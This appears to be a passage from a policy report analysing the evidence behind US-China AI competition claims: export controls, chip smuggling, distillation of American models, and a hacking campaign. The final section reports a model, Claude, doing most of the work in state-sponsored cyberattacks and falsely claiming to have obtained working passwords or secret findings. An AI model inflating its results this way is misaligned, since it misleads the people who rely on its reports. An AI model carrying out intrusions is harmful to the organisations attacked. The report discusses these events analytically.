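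Rendall and colleagues add the danger that the winner might lose control of its own system, which the usual version of the argument leaves out. As a rough illustration, suppose that without a testing rule the United States has an 80% chance of finishing first, that whoever finishes first has a 10% chance of losing control, and that losing to China and losing control are equally bad. The chance of a bad outcome is then 10% plus a fifth of the remaining 90%, or 28%. If the rule cuts the risk of losing control to 7% and the American chance of finishing first to 78%, the total falls slightly, to about 27.5%. If it cuts the American chance to 75% instead, the total rises to about 30%.

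These numbers are invented, and no company that invokes the race has published its own. Without them, "we can't afford to lose to China" can be used equally well to argue for or against the rule. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes companies citing the race to oppose specific regulations, but a company could also cite it to support better security at its own laboratories, which would make it harder for China to catch up by stealing the company's work.

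### Who funds the critics

The critics have interests too. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks and until recently called Open Philanthropy. It also funds the Tarbell Center, where Lu is a resident journalist. Its grantees generally want stronger safety rules for AI companies, so an article that undermines the best-known argument against such rules serves the foundation's aims.

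But the same foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI, has close links with Anthropic, and funded RAND and CSET, which helped to shape the Biden administration's chip controls. Lu's article discloses the funding and criticises all of these organisations. Its account of the Biden years therefore goes partly against its own interest, so a reader can trust it more than its account of the investors around Trump. Abiri teaches at Peking University, a Chinese state institution with a stake in how Americans see China, but also accuses Beijing of loosening its rules to win the race.

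The other side's funding is usually larger and more closely tied to particular bills. Meta funds the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements about the AI race in 2025. Its chief executive says a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund that has raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies it thinks would help China gain superiority in AI. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI rules, the American Edge Project's chief executive said American politicians who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

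Most of the critics' claims about China's plans and spending come from published documents, which a sceptical official can read without trusting the people who paid for the research. Their claims about motives are harder to check. The official who dismissed Altman's warning as a sales pitch was judging Altman's motive, but the warning would have been just as wrong if Altman had believed it.

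## Two opposite pieces of advice on selling AI chips to China

Anthropic and Nvidia agree that America has to stay ahead of China in AI. Anthropic concludes that the government should keep advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia concludes that the government should let it sell them there. Each company gains if officials stop believing the other, so their dispute comes close to one in which competition should bring out the truth. Some of the truth did come out, but late and mostly with the help of prosecutors and reporters.

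### How each company reaches its conclusion

The fullest version of the case for controls is Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department that April. Anthropic argued that a model's ability depends on its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, and that China has talent, capital and electricity but too few good chips. Huawei's newest chip did half as much work per watt as Nvidia's, and because chips had been doubling in power about every two years, a country stuck with old ones would fall further behind each year. Anthropic expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields as early as late 2026 or 2027, and wanted the widest possible gap by then.

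Anthropic estimated that by 2027, training a model on older chips could cost ten times as much as training it on new ones. If the cost of training on new chips halves every two years, a tenfold gap takes about six and a half years to open, so the estimate fits a country stuck with chips of roughly 2020 quality. Nvidia's H200 first shipped in 2024, so on the same assumption, training on it in 2027 would cost a little under three times as much as training on new chips. This helps to explain why Anthropic later fought over that chip.

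The argument is weak where it infers better models from more computing power. Anthropic cited Epoch AI's finding that since late 2021 American laboratories had increased the computing power they used for training about fivefold a year, and Chinese laboratories only threefold. At those rates, the ratio between them grows almost fivefold in three years, yet Chinese models stayed roughly seven months behind on average. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy and a former official in Biden's White House, responds that the right question is where China would be without the controls. That's a fair question, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

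Anthropic's commercial interest is easy to see. In an interview, ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra said that American hardware should not help Chinese data centres reach the frontier or "compete with U.S. companies". Anthropic also buys chips, which it says are in short supply. In September 2025, however, it stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they are based, and lost customers as a result. It then asked Congress to consider similar limits for the whole industry, which would stop its rivals from picking up those customers.

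Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that America is better off if China depends on American-designed chips than if it has none. On this view, Chinese developers will build AI anyway. If they write their software for Nvidia's chips, switching will be hard, but if they can't get those chips, they will write it for Huawei's, and Huawei will become a stronger competitor everywhere. Sales to China also help pay for research on the next generation of American chips. Nvidia shipped about $12 billion worth of H20 chips to China in 2024, and Chinese firms had ordered $16 billion more by early 2025, according to press reports that Anthropic cited.

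This reasoning assumes that Chinese leaders will accept the dependence. Chhabra said that in other industries they had bought a technology until they could make it, then pushed out the American supplier, and he challenged listeners to name a sector where "addiction" had worked. When the interviewer pointed out that Anthropic, Chhabra's own company, trains on Amazon's Trainium chips, he replied that if Anthropic could manage without Nvidia's software, a determined state probably could too. This is better evidence than most in the dispute because it describes something Anthropic had done.

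### The Diffusion Rule and the baby bumps

The Biden administration's January 2025 framework, known as the Diffusion Rule, covered chips as well as model weights. It put close allies in one tier and adversaries in another, and limited how many chips most other countries could buy. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes it as possibly the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history. The rule was to take effect on 15 May 2025.

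Nvidia and Microsoft had spent months lobbying the Trump administration to completely overhaul chip export policy, according to The National's *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip export debate* (2025). Anthropic wanted the administration to keep the existing export rule and tighten it. Under the rule, buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence, so a smuggler could place several orders just under the limit.

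Smuggling was central to Anthropic's case. In its blog post *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), the company wrote that China had sophisticated smuggling operations and that people had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed graphics chips alongside live lobsters. Fortune reported that Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales".

Nvidia had a point about the baby bumps. A footnote in Anthropic's full comment traces the story to a 2022 report about a traveller who tried to get more than 200 Intel desktop processors past customs. Those processors had nothing to do with AI. Anthropic also described a "major smuggling operation" that sent 53,000 chips worth $12 million to China through a South Korean company. At about $226 each, these can't have been the chips that frontier models need, since an H100 cost around $23,500 by Anthropic's own figures.

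But Nvidia's reply addressed the weakest examples. Anthropic had also cited a case in Singapore involving $390 million worth of servers, and a news report that several smuggling networks regularly handled deals of over $100 million. Everything it cited was public, so an official could have separated the strong cases from the weak ones in an afternoon, though Anthropic made this harder by putting a weak one in its blog post.

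In May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, according to Just Security. On 17 May, after the decision, Huang told Bloomberg News in Taipei that "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (2025). He added that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes, which was true, but smugglers could send smaller servers and single chips as ordinary freight with false paperwork.

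### The H20, blocked and unblocked

Anthropic initially had more success on the H20, the chip Nvidia designed to comply with Biden's limits. In March 2025 it told the administration that the controls missed the H20 and that officials could "close this loophole", according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). The Commerce Department blocked H20 sales the following month. Only the timing suggests that Anthropic's advice mattered, and former officials from Trump's first term shared Anthropic's view of the H20.

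Anthropic's argument also applies less well to the H20 than to other chips, because the H20 is better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. Controls on it would do more to limit how many people could use a Chinese model than to limit how good the model was.

Huang then lobbied Trump in person, and by late July the administration had let H20 sales resume, according to Phenomenal World. Nvidia's argument for selling was publicly known, but Huang made the appeal that mattered privately, to the one person who could reverse the decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials were furious and told developers not to buy H20s. A few weeks later, China's internet regulator banned purchases of any Nvidia chips.

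The dependence argument has been harder to defend since then. An American official can hardly justify the policy to Congress without revealing its purpose to Beijing, which has every reason to resist it. Nvidia's supporters can reply that Chinese leaders had already learned from years of export controls not to rely on American suppliers, so the controls ruined a strategy that might once have worked. Chhabra partly agrees, but he thinks Chinese leaders learned this when the first Trump administration acted against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei, and that nobody can undo it.

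### The H200

By late 2025 the administration had ruled out selling Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell series, to China. The next question was whether to sell the H200, which was far more powerful than the H20. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) urged a Senate subcommittee on 2 December to resist pressure for H200 sales. He compared relaxing the controls to the Clinton administration's decision to let China into the World Trade Organization.

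His strongest figures were that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. He cited June testimony by Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The figures may well be right, but a senator who had attended all three hearings could easily have counted one government estimate as several sources.

Trump authorised the sales within a week. At about the same time, prosecutors announced charges over the smuggling of H100s and H200s (TechRadar, *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips*). One US attorney called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority".

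Little trade followed at first. By about May 2026, about ten Chinese firms had reportedly received clearance to buy H200s, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Digital Citizen's *Nvidia CEO urges Supermicro to tighten compliance*. Huang said that Nvidia's market share in China had "dropped to zero", which also supported his argument that controls were making America lose a market.

Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged that figure in a June letter to Nvidia, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She quoted Culper Research, which claimed China had driven more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026 through smuggling and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Culper is a short-seller and profits if Nvidia's shares fall, so its figure warrants as much caution as Huang's. The two figures might be compatible if Huang was counting chips Nvidia sold to Chinese customers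 and Culper was counting chips that ended up serving them.

### What the prosecutors found

The prosecutions showed that chips were being smuggled on a large scale. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company pleaded guilty in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors allege that a related group replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, Sandkyan, and declared the chips as generic computer parts.

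In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three more people over servers they had allegedly ordered in the names of Thai companies since 2023.

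The largest case that same month involved three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, Wally Liaw. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers for them in 2024 and 2025. It alleges that at least $510 million of these went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, when Anthropic published its blog post, Nvidia mocked it and Huang gave his interview in Taipei.

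The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to fool the manufacturer's auditors. Ting-Wei Sun, a broker accused of using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies before a Commerce Department inspection, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

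Anthropic was right about the smuggling, and if anything its examples were too small, but that doesn't mean it was right about policy. Smuggling shows that Chinese buyers want American chips badly enough to commit crimes for them. This supports Anthropic's view that Chinese chips aren't good enough, but also Nvidia's view that Chinese developers would stay with American chips if they could. The $160 million and $510 million together equal about a twentieth of Nvidia's legal H20 sales to China in 2024. Investigators surely missed a lot, but the decisions on legal sales may still have mattered more than the smuggling.

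### Huang before the Senate

On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had publicly acknowledged the smuggling. He blamed a supply chain too complicated to follow and said the chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer", according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He insisted that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules.

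Huang's remarks about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, were more damaging. He had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later tried to check the shipments itself and got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". It stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia still had no proof of smuggling.

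Huang also acknowledged a past relationship with a Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, who US officials say had contact with a Chinese spy agency. He had not reported the relationship to Nvidia's board or the government. He said he had given her no sensitive information and did not believe she was a spy.

Huang defended his record at the hearing, saying "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). Warren said that he had repeatedly lied (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). His Taipei interview could be defended narrowly, since "no evidence" can mean "no proof" and Nvidia may have had only suspicions in May 2025. But he was speaking about a month before Nvidia cut off a large customer, and a listener would have wanted to know that the government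 was already investigating it.

Huang's next denial is harder to defend. Warren's letter cites a Bloomberg interview of 20 November 2025 in which he said there was no diversion. That same day, the Justice Department announced the Florida arrests, and Nvidia had already been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for five months.

Export law gives a chipmaker mixed incentives to find out where its products go. Many violations depend on what the seller knew, so a company that investigates a customer may learn something that makes its next sale illegal. BIS tries to counter this by warning companies that ignoring red flags can count as knowledge, and that deliberate blindness makes a penalty worse. To its credit, Nvidia investigated Megaspeed and stopped selling to it. It then said nothing publicly about this for about eighteen months, during which Trump allowed H20 sales to resume and authorised sales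 of the H200.

It is still unclear how much the administration knew at the time. It can't have relied on Nvidia to learn that Megaspeed was under suspicion, because the government had opened the investigation. According to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026), a Republican senator has demanded the letters from the Commerce Department that would show what officials told Nvidia. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), the committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

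The Senate passed an AI export control amendment in October 2025, and on 4 December, days before Trump's H200 decision, senators announced a bill to stop him from easing the limits. Neither measure prevented that decision. Lawmakers are now considering the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar Blackwell sales, and the Chip Security Act. As introduced in 2025, the latter would require a way to verify the location of exported chips and make exporters report diversion to BIS. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, endorsed the chip measures on the day of Huang's testimony. Until Congress votes, the president's policy stands, with H200 sales legal under licence and Blackwell sales barred.

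Scott had treated trust as the central question, asking at the hearing whether the government could entrust companies with America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Distrust of the companies is a good reason to pass a tracking and reporting rule, but a weaker reason to ban Blackwell sales, because whether Huang was candid about smuggling has little to do with whether legal sales would keep China dependent on American chips. Congress relied on similarly weak reasoning over Hughes and Loral's satellites in 1998. Beijing's instruction to its own companies to stop buying Nvidia chips is better evidence for the Blackwell ban.

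### What neither company had reason to reveal

The companies' opposed interests helped officials less than they might have hoped, because Anthropic, which wanted the truth about smuggling to come out, had only newspaper reports as evidence. Nvidia had customer records and knew about an inspection that had gone badly. The proof came from people who could make arrests or search court papers and corporate records, and reporters had written about Megaspeed more than a year before Huang discussed it in public. A duty to tell BIS whenever a customer refuses an inspection would have helped officials more than either company's submissions.

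Some facts would have embarrassed both companies. Chips were scarce, so an H200 sold to Shanghai may have left an American customer waiting. If Nvidia had published its waiting lists, it would have weakened its claim that sales to China do not hurt America. The lists would also have shown how much Anthropic and other developers stood to gain from fewer competing buyers, which would have made Anthropic's advice look less public-spirited. Officials never got a clear account of who was waiting for chips and for how long. Neither company had much reason to draw attention to Nvidia's investment in Anthropic.

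Neither company would welcome an honest estimate of how well the controls work, either. Nvidia benefits most if officials think the controls are futile. Anthropic needs them to work well enough to be worth keeping but let enough chips through to need tightening. A finding that they slow China modestly, while substantially reducing American sales and helping Huawei somewhat, would not suit either company.

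Chinese companies can also rent American chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. This worried Scott, and Anthropic wants to restrict it. The data centre operators know how much computing they rent out, but they took little part in the argument.

Anthropic returned to the subject in a 2026 policy paper. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, the paper cites an estimate that Huawei's total computing capacity would be only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If the estimate is right, Nvidia's warning about Huawei looks exaggerated, but it is harder to explain how Chinese models stay so close to American ones. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories smuggle chips, rent them abroad and train on the outputs of American models. Officials can investigate smuggling and rental without Anthropic's help, but they depend on American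 developers for evidence of training on model outputs.

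## Company reports that Chinese laboratories copy or misuse American models

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on competition with China, accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of training its models on the output of American ones. DeepSeek's cheap R1 model had alarmed American investors a year earlier. Training one model on another's output, known as distillation, is a common technique that saves money because developers pay for each good answer once and use it many times. American companies distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, and OpenAI said DeepSeek was doing so while hiding its identity.

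### Two statements in February

The committee had heard much of this before. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out, according to Taipei Times (2026). In 2025 the committee itself judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had distilled American models, as Mahmood noted in testimony to it in April 2026. In the memo, OpenAI added that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions and that the employees had written code to collect answers automatically, according to The News International.

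Outsiders could not inspect the account records behind these statements. The memo itself was hardly confidential. Seetharaman and Arámburo (2026) reported on it for Reuters the same day in *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*, and FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, treated it as a public release in *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

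Eleven days later, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese laboratories had used approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three in Washington, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges.

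Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in these attributions, which it based on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, other companies' sightings of the same users. It had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. It published none of the underlying records, and it had a decent reason not to, because they would show copiers how it catches them. As a result, others could only repeat its figures, and they sometimes did so inexactly. An article in Just Security, for example, changed "approximately 24,000" to "more than 24,000".

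Google also reported an attack that month, involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Three companies with separate records had now made the same complaint, so probably none of them invented it. But all three would gain if Washington acted against Chinese laboratories, so none had a reason to point out weaknesses in the others' accounts.

### From complaint to government position

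The House Foreign Affairs Committee acted first, approving the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign organisations that had extracted the abilities of closed American models, and the department would publish a list of attackers. A committee of officials would vote on whether to put offenders on the Entity List, and the president could choose to freeze their American assets. As introduced, the bill required the vote only for copying after the first assessment, so the 16 million exchanges would not have triggered a vote.

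Much of the evidence would come from the companies. They could submit it in confidence, and the government could not publish confidential information without their permission, so a laboratory might be publicly listed without seeing the main evidence against it. Companies would also help define the offence, because breaking their terms of service could be enough. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) supports the bill in principle but thought this definition too broad. In *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) described a related proposal that Congress require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. That seems a small requirement for imposing a sanction. The bill had not become law by early December.

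Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, followed with a memo to federal agencies on 23 April. He wrote that the government had "information indicating" industrial-scale copying by organisations based mainly in China. He named no companies, as Defense One (2026) noted, and did not publish the information. The next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the State Department told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three laboratories Anthropic had named. This match would be expected if the companies were the government's main source, but it doesn't prove that the government had no evidence of its own.

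The government also had its own reasons to make the accusation. Trump was preparing to visit Beijing the following month to seek economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and a public grievance can be useful in a negotiation. Kratsios wrote that copied models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", a limitation that companies tended to leave out, as Asia Times reported his words. The Chinese embassy called the memo's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

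Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July. Within a week, Kratsios accused the company of covertly distilling Fable, then Anthropic's most advanced public model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Anthropic was the most likely source of a claim about who had been querying Fable, though the cloud companies that resell its models might also have noticed signs of distillation.

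### Six companies named, and a second House report

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that went much further than Kratsios's April memo. The agencies accused six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models and listed which models each had targeted, 18 of them in Moonshot's case, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

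The National Security Agency intercepts foreign communications, so it may well have had evidence from inside China. Most of what the agencies published, such as dates, volumes and the names of the models, would appear in an American company's logs. But the agencies also claimed to know which Chinese models the answers had helped to train. Logs alone can't establish this, since they don't show what a customer did with the answers. The agencies needed either a source inside the laboratories or an inference from timing, like Anthropic's comparison of MiniMax's activity with its public release plans. They did not make clear which they had.

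They also criticized the $5.6 million training cost that had made DeepSeek famous, because it left out the cost of the copied data. The criticism is fair, but the fees for that data were probably trivial. Even at ten cents each, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have cost only $15,000. The larger omission is what American companies had spent to build the models that gave the answers.

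On 20 November the House committees on homeland security and on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They had worked on it for seven months, and one of their findings was that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". They had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. These companies could show how American businesses adopt Chinese models, but they had no special knowledge of copying. The committees' information about copying came from the September advisory, classified briefings and conversations with frontier developers. The committees put some of their material in a classified annex.

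By the end of November, an official could have cited two company statements, a White House memo, an advisory from three agencies and a congressional report, all in agreement. Some of these are almost certainly based on the same company logs. Nobody without a security clearance can tell how much evidence the intelligence agencies added.

### No listing for copying

The Entity List was the obvious penalty, but by mid-October the Commerce Department had not used it against any company for distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Commerce had almost stopped using the list for anything, so a lack of evidence was probably not the main reason. From 2018 to 2024 it added names every 35 days on average, but between October 2025 and late June 2026 it added none, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their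 Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026).

DeepSeek was one of the companies awaiting an Entity List decision in June, and sources said that officials had approved some listings without publishing them, according to MEXC's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told reporters that trade policy was overshadowing the list (Malay Mail, 2026). A listing could be expensive because China has a strong hold on the rare earth minerals that American carmakers and defence contractors need. In July, Commerce was formally investigating whether companies such as Moonshot had access to advanced American chips, but an official still described talk of listing Moonshot as preliminary, according to Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*.

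Adding a laboratory to the Entity List might not have achieved much anyway, because a laboratory that reaches a model through someone else's account can get answers without an export licence. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025, yet the agencies accused it in September of extracting billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by the middle of 2026.

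The disclosures changed what the government said much more than what it did to the companies it accused. They led to warnings, diplomatic messages, a unanimous committee vote and plans for sharing information, but no publicly known penalty for copying as of mid-October.

### Did copying happen, and does it explain China's progress?

The companies and their supporters often combine four claims: that Chinese laboratories copied American models, that this explains their progress, that it endangers security, and that tighter chip controls are the remedy. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weaker for the later ones.

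Chinese laboratories do copy American models. The best evidence that doesn't depend on American companies is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, which AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried on 17 November. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described taking about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, translating them and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI models to write training material in other languages. Both groups published their methods, which suggests they saw nothing shameful in them. Their papers don't confirm that DeepSeek or MiniMax used fraudulent accounts, so that claim still rests on reports from the companies and the agencies.

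Helen Toner, who directs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, also accepts that copying happens, and told senators on 22 April that there was "strong evidence" of it (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, when she voted to remove Sam Altman, so she has little reason to do the company favours.

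China's Commerce Ministry replied to the Moonshot accusation in late July. In the statement, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the spokesperson said the charges lacked "any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET's introduction notes that the ministry both denied the practice and called it widespread. The charge of a double standard has some force, since artists, authors and media organisations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission. But the charge bears on whether copying is wrong, not on whether it happened. Chinese regulators were a little more accommodating in private. According to a US official, they defended distillation as a standard technique at a July meeting with American officials in Chengdu but said they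 were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

Experts disagree with the agencies on the second claim, that copying explains China's progress. Toner testified that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese companies keep up, and that public information doesn't show how much it helps. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Even the article in Just Security, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory, and that the debate had so far relied on disclosures by the targeted companies. That was in the spring, but the public part of the September advisory did not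 really supply the missing evidence.

The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the copying helped. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 words, they would total 16 billion words, less than 1% of a training collection of two trillion. But developers mostly use such material late in training, when a small amount of good data can matter a lot. The Shanghai team thought 10,750 examples were worth using, and Anthropic's figure for DeepSeek is 14 times that. To measure the effect properly, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the Chinese laboratories could do.

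The closest thing to a test came in November. Z.AI missed the planned release date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had got better at blocking distillation, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). This is stronger evidence than anything the American companies have said about Z.AI, since it amounts to an admission that the company was relying on their models. But it comes from one anonymous person, who may have wanted to blame someone else for the delay. On 23 November Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said that a new design let it match models up to four times its size. If that is true, it supports Toner's view that Chinese engineers are doing much of the work themselves.

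### Is it dangerous, and are chips the answer?

Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards, so dangerous abilities spread without protection. Officials have some evidence of their own. In 2025 the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tested DeepSeek's models and found that they lagged American ones in performance and security, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. By late 2026 NIST had identified a Z.AI model as the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks. The House committees also cited public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in the autumn had used a Chinese-made tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

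Open-weight models are dangerous whether their developers copied American models or started from scratch, because anyone can strip the safeguards from a Chinese or American open-weight model for a few thousand dollars. Copying adds to the danger only to the extent that it lets Chinese developers build models with dangerous abilities sooner. That depends on the second claim, which nobody has established.

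The fourth claim, which has the most money at stake, is that distillation strengthens the case for export controls. In its February statement, Anthropic wrote that people wrongly take rapid Chinese advances as a sign that the controls are failing. It argued that the advances depend "in significant part" on American models, and that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

This is partly right, since a laboratory still needs chips to train on the answers it collects. But the American company's chips produce those answers, so a laboratory that copies needs fewer of its own. Reuters drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's, that distillation could undercut the controls. Both can be true, because a laboratory with few chips may rely more on copying and still be unable to copy as much as it would like. Anthropic's version is hard to disprove, because the company could credit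 the controls if Chinese models fall behind and blame copying if they catch up.

A rule that took effect on 19 November may help to settle this. The Commerce Department now requires licences that restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of American computing power in foreign data centres. According to Reuters' sources, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses that access entirely. This is decent evidence that chips matter to Moonshot, but it reveals little about copying, because a laboratory needs chips to train any kind of model.

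The most direct remedy is for American companies to check their customers more carefully and detect copying sooner. If the account of Z.AI's delay is accurate, such measures have already slowed one laboratory without a new law. Stricter checks hurt the companies because they also catch legitimate customers, as Toner warned, whereas chip controls hurt Nvidia. Toner also warned senators against letting companies use worries about theft as an excuse to tell the government less about their own models. Companies have been less eager to share that information than to report copying.

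### The hacking campaign of November 2025

On 13 November 2025, three months before it accused the three laboratories, Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack.

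Security researchers complained that Anthropic gave them too little to check. Security companies that report a hacking group usually publish technical traces, such as the network addresses the attackers used, so that other defenders can search their own systems for them and compare the group with those they already know. Anthropic published no such traces and named no victims. It also did not explain how it calculated the 80 to 90% figure, which could mean a share of the steps, the time or the commands. A day later, it corrected its announcement, which had said that the model made thousands of requests per second. It meant thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

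Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so officials may have seen more than the public did. Officials could also have asked the victims, who had no stake in Anthropic's reputation. A government can therefore check this report more easily than the claims about DeepSeek, for which much of the evidence is in China.

Anthropic admitted that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic described this as an obstacle to fully automatic attacks. The admission makes the report more believable. The rest of the report was useful to Anthropic even though it described an abuse of its own service, because a model that can run most of a hacking campaign is evidently very capable.

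After Senator Chris Murphy responded to Anthropic's report by calling for AI regulation to become an immediate national priority, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun said they were scaring everyone with dubious studies in order to regulate open-source models out of existence. He had an interest too, since Meta published open-weight models. His accusation does not fit the report well, because Anthropic mainly advised defenders to use AI as well and share information about threats, rather than advising governments to restrict open models. Even if LeCun was right about the motive, the attacks could still have happened.

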